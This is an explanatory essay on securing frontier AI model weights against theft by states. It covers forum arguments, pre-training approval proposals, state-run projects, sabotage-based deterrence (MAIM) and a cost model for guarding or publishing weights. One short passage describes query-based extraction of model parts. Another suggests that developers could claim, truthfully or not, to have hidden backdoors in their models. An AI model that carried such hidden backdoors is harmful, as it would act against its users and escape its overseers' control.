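People who say that weights "cannot be secured" may mean that no defence will ever keep out a top state, that no defence can do so yet, or that a good enough defence costs more than any company will pay. The best response depends on which of these is true. If security will always be impossible, a government data centre can't keep out a top state any more than a private one can. If security is only too expensive for a company, the government can pay for it.

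### An argument about state-proof security

In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, one reader wrote that a company whose AI makes research ten times faster would need state-proof security. Another replied, "That's not a thing." The first then explained that state-proof meant an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years.

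The sceptic asked whether "top-priority" meant that the theft was as important to China as the survival of its state. The sceptic wrote that no measures would give 80 per cent protection against an attack with that priority, "short of just not creating the target". The first commenter had only meant one of China's three most important cyberattacks of the year, which is roughly RAND's OC5. The sceptic still doubted that anyone could protect a file in use against such an attack for two years.

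Their disagreement about whether state-proof security exists had narrowed to one probability over one period. The period matters a great deal, and the table assumes the risk of theft is the same every month.

| Chance of no theft in two years | In three months | In six months | In one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| 80% | 97% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| 30% | 86% | 74% | 55% | 5% |
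| 10% | 75% | 56% | 32% | Under 1% |

Someone who gives a developer only a 30 per cent chance of protecting a model's weights for two years should still expect them to stay secure for six months, which is about as long as closed models stay ahead of open ones at hacking. Two people with the same forecast could disagree about whether weights can be secured because one means a model that will be obsolete in six months and the other means one that will still be dangerous in five years.

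However, the risk probably changes over time. A state that has prepared for years may already have a way in when the developer finishes the model, so most of the risk could come in the first few weeks. In that case, the short-term figures understate the risk.

The sceptic's doubts were about a file "in use", and they are most convincing for models that serve customers. Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while knowing that nobody can extract its weights. After decades of trial and error, he said, engineers know that they can use an encryption key 100 million times without revealing it. They have no such experience with weights, and researchers have already extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A developer that keeps a model on an isolated network and serves no customers avoids this problem.

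The sceptic also predicted that nobody would adopt RAND's measures, even if they were necessary. In the sceptic's account, clients of security firms had often asked for a high level of assurance, refused to do what it required, and then installed something inadequate instead. This prediction depends on what companies will pay for, so a government could change the outcome by funding the measures or requiring them by law.

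When asked for a better strategy, the sceptic leaned towards preparing for the harm that follows a theft, but thought companies would not do this because it would mean accepting that their defences will probably fail. Anthropic has since conceded that it does not meet the standard for security against the strongest attackers, so this obstacle may be smaller than it seemed.

### Approval before training

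A regulator that inspects a model only before its release may be too late to prevent theft, because the weights are on the developer's machines as soon as training ends. *Certified Safe* (2024) therefore proposes requiring American companies to get federal permission before training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The procedure follows the Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new aircraft.

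A company would describe the model, predict its abilities at several points during training, and name the data centres it planned to use. The regulator would certify each data centre up to a security level, which could be based, like RAND's levels, on the attackers the site can stop. A model with greater predicted abilities would need a more secure site. If the model turned out much more capable than predicted, for example by matching the best in the world when training was only a third complete, the regulator could demand better security or halt the training.

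Under this rule, a company could still train a modest model at a site with moderate security. The rule would amount to a ban only for models that need more protection than anyone can provide. With today's defences, a strict regulator would have to refuse any model whose theft by China would be disastrous. That ban would last until someone built a secure enough site, and would be permanent if that is impossible.

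The proposal has several weak points, some of which *Certified Safe* acknowledges. Secret use of a model inside the company is much harder to detect than secret large-scale training, which the paper considers fairly easy to detect because few data centres are capable of it. After a supervised training run, staff could copy the model to other machines for their own work, and those machines might have none of the security that the regulator had checked.

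The threshold would also weaken as methods improve. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, then after two years a company could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only about 1.25 × 10²⁵, and would not need permission.

*Certified Safe* suggests that the government could begin by requiring approval before models are released, and add approval before training once models become more likely targets for theft. In 2024 that was a reasonable way to limit the regulatory burden. By late 2026 models could find large numbers of zero-day vulnerabilities, so the condition for adding approval before training has probably been met.

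Certification might also deter some thieves. If they know the government requires strong security, an expensive operation will seem less likely to be worth the money, even if the company has quietly dropped some of the measures. This is a version of the cost-raising argument, and it probably works better against criminals than against a state with a spy in the company.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) make a similar but less detailed recommendation in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They want the government to ensure that protections are in place before anyone develops sufficiently capable systems, because a theft could leave the government much less able to respond to an emergency. They also suggest placing inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as the government does at nuclear plants.

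Companies already set their own security thresholds, but can change them. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard about a week before announcing that the standard was in effect. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". Anthropic called the change minor, but he replied that outsiders don't know how many employees the new exemption covers. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the threshold.

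A stricter policy would pause all frontier training until security catches up. If only one company pauses, its competitors will still train models and may guard them badly. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to a voluntary pause, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

### State-protected development

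Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state protection in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he complained that AI companies compare their security to "random tech startups" instead of "key national defense projects". He thought the companies could barely keep out amateurs, let alone China's Ministry of State Security.

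Aschenbrenner accepted that the theft of GPT-4 would hardly matter. He worried about the weights of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work, which he thought might arrive in 2027. He also worried about the research secrets behind AGI, which companies were already developing. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected the US government to nationalise this research, partly to stop theft. In a podcast that *Control Plane* quotes, he predicted a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers. At the very least, he said, intelligence agencies "need to run security for these labs".

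*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls all the leading American AI companies "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). The claim is close to Marc Andreessen's that they were "fully penetrated", but the report uses it to support deeper government involvement. The report also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

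State protection of weights makes sense only if somebody can secure them. Supporters who say weights cannot be secured must therefore mean that companies cannot do it yet or will not pay for it. IFP makes both claims in its proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. It argues that if national security depended on AI systems tomorrow, the United States would still be years away from protecting them, and that companies have too little reason to close the gap themselves. Under the proposal, the government would own the most secure data centres and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories.

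Besides money, a government can provide secret intelligence about foreign spies and vet staff more strictly. It can also keep a model off the internet more easily than a company can, because it has no paying customers to serve. But the staffing problems Thiergart described would remain. AI Frontiers reports that, by some measures, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, so many of them might not pass the vetting. However, the strictest rules need to apply only to the few people who work directly with frontier weights.

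*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that state-proof security has another drawback. It would slow safety research a lot, along with work on making models more capable. State protection also doesn't guarantee secrecy. At least four spies passed secrets out of Los Alamos despite its fences and censors.

A national project could also reduce the risk of theft by giving thieves one target instead of several. Suppose three companies have similar models, and a rival state has an independent 30 per cent chance of stealing each one. Its chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. A single national project might attract the state's best operations and have a 50 per cent chance of losing its weights. The project would be less secure than any one of the companies, but the state would be less likely to get a frontier model.

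The main objections to a national project have little to do with theft. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner fears more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues think that China would see such a project from space and try to stop it rather than wait to live under American dominance. Securing the weights would not prevent this, because a rival can sabotage a project without stealing anything.

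### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely on this vulnerability for deterrence. They argue that if one state tries to dominate the others with AI, or seems likely to lose control of it, its rivals will sabotage the project. If every state knows this, each has a reason to hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers in the Cold War.

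They list the possible actions in order of severity. A state would begin by spying on AI researchers' phones and messages. It might then secretly steal weights, spoil training runs, or make chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and their power stations, then missiles, and finally a wider conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime and notes that the threat of attack alone might deter countries from provocative projects, but that states might also carry out the attacks.

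Hendrycks and colleagues call security against a superpower "implausible", but most of their reasons are about its drawbacks. It could take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals alone make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They also think it would increase the risk of escalation. They compare strong defences for AI projects to the anti-missile systems that the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972, so that both sides would remain vulnerable.

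MAIM doesn't depend on weights being easy to steal. A state can cut the power to a data centre even if nobody could copy the weights stored there. The state only needs to know about the project and be able to damage it.

Easy theft may make sabotage less likely, because a state that can copy every new model has less reason to destroy the project that produces them. A state shut out by better security may turn to sabotage instead. Inspections could reduce this danger by showing rivals what a project is doing without giving them the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out such inspections and report only whether the site is following the rules.

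Deterrence also fails if rivals notice a project too late. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which automated research compresses ten years of AI progress into one. At that speed, if a rival takes three months to discover the project, it has already made two and a half years of progress.

Threats of sabotage do not deter terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues still want weights to be secure against well-funded terrorist groups and against insiders who would leak them on principle. They think that publishing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

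Even people who have given up on keeping China out want better security than OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have. The level they want is close to RAND's SL3, which the two companies had barely reached, if at all, by December 2026.

Another proposal is a cheap way to make stolen weights less useful. A company could announce that it has hidden backdoors in its models, whether or not this is true. A foreign army would then have to worry that its stolen copy might act against it.

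### If security is a matter of degree

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* describes protecting an AI project from ordinary criminals as "difficult but not extraordinarily difficult", and protecting it from a state as extremely difficult. If security is a matter of degree in this way, the best policy depends on the model.

Suppose a developer can refuse to build a model, build it and guard the weights, or build it and publish the weights. Refusing has a net benefit of zero. Building the model brings benefits of 100, and publishing it adds another 20. A rival state that gets the model does harm *S*, and after a release everyone else together does harm *E*. If the developer guards the weights, only the state can steal them, with probability *p*. The table gives the net benefit of each choice for three invented models.

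| Model | *S* | *E* | Guarded, *p* = 0.2 | Guarded, *p* = 0.5 | Guarded, *p* = 0.9 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless | 20 | 5 | 96 | 90 | 82 | 95 |
| Dangerous | 120 | 40 | 76 | 40 | −8 | −40 |
| Extremely dangerous | 400 | 200 | 20 | −100 | −260 | −480 |

A high chance of theft is a good reason to publish the mostly harmless model, but a reason not to build the dangerous one. Even if theft were certain, guarding the dangerous model would score −20 and publishing it −40, so the developer should do neither.

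The claim that states will steal the weights is therefore not enough to justify publishing every model. For every model, the benefits of release must also outweigh the harm that everyone else would do with the weights. The five-premise case for release leaves out this comparison because it rests on the assumption that only states matter.

"Never build" also requires that the expected harm from theft exceed the benefits for every model, which is false for the mostly harmless one. Refusing to build a model has a net value of zero only if nobody else builds it instead. The LessWrong sceptic thought that adequate security would practically shut a company down and leave the field to less careful competitors. A ban would have to cover those competitors, including foreign ones.

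A capability threshold for training is easier to defend, because it allows for different models and different levels of security. In this example, the dangerous model is worth building if the chance of theft is below 83 per cent, and the extremely dangerous one only if it is below 25 per cent. A regulator could approve the first at a moderately secure site and refuse the second until a much more secure site was available.

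The LessWrong commenters could agree on much of this. Suppose both models stay dangerous for two years. The sceptic thinks the chance of theft in that time is 70 per cent, while the other commenter expects 10 to 20 per cent at SL5. Both commenters would approve the dangerous model at an SL5 site and disagree only about the extremely dangerous one.
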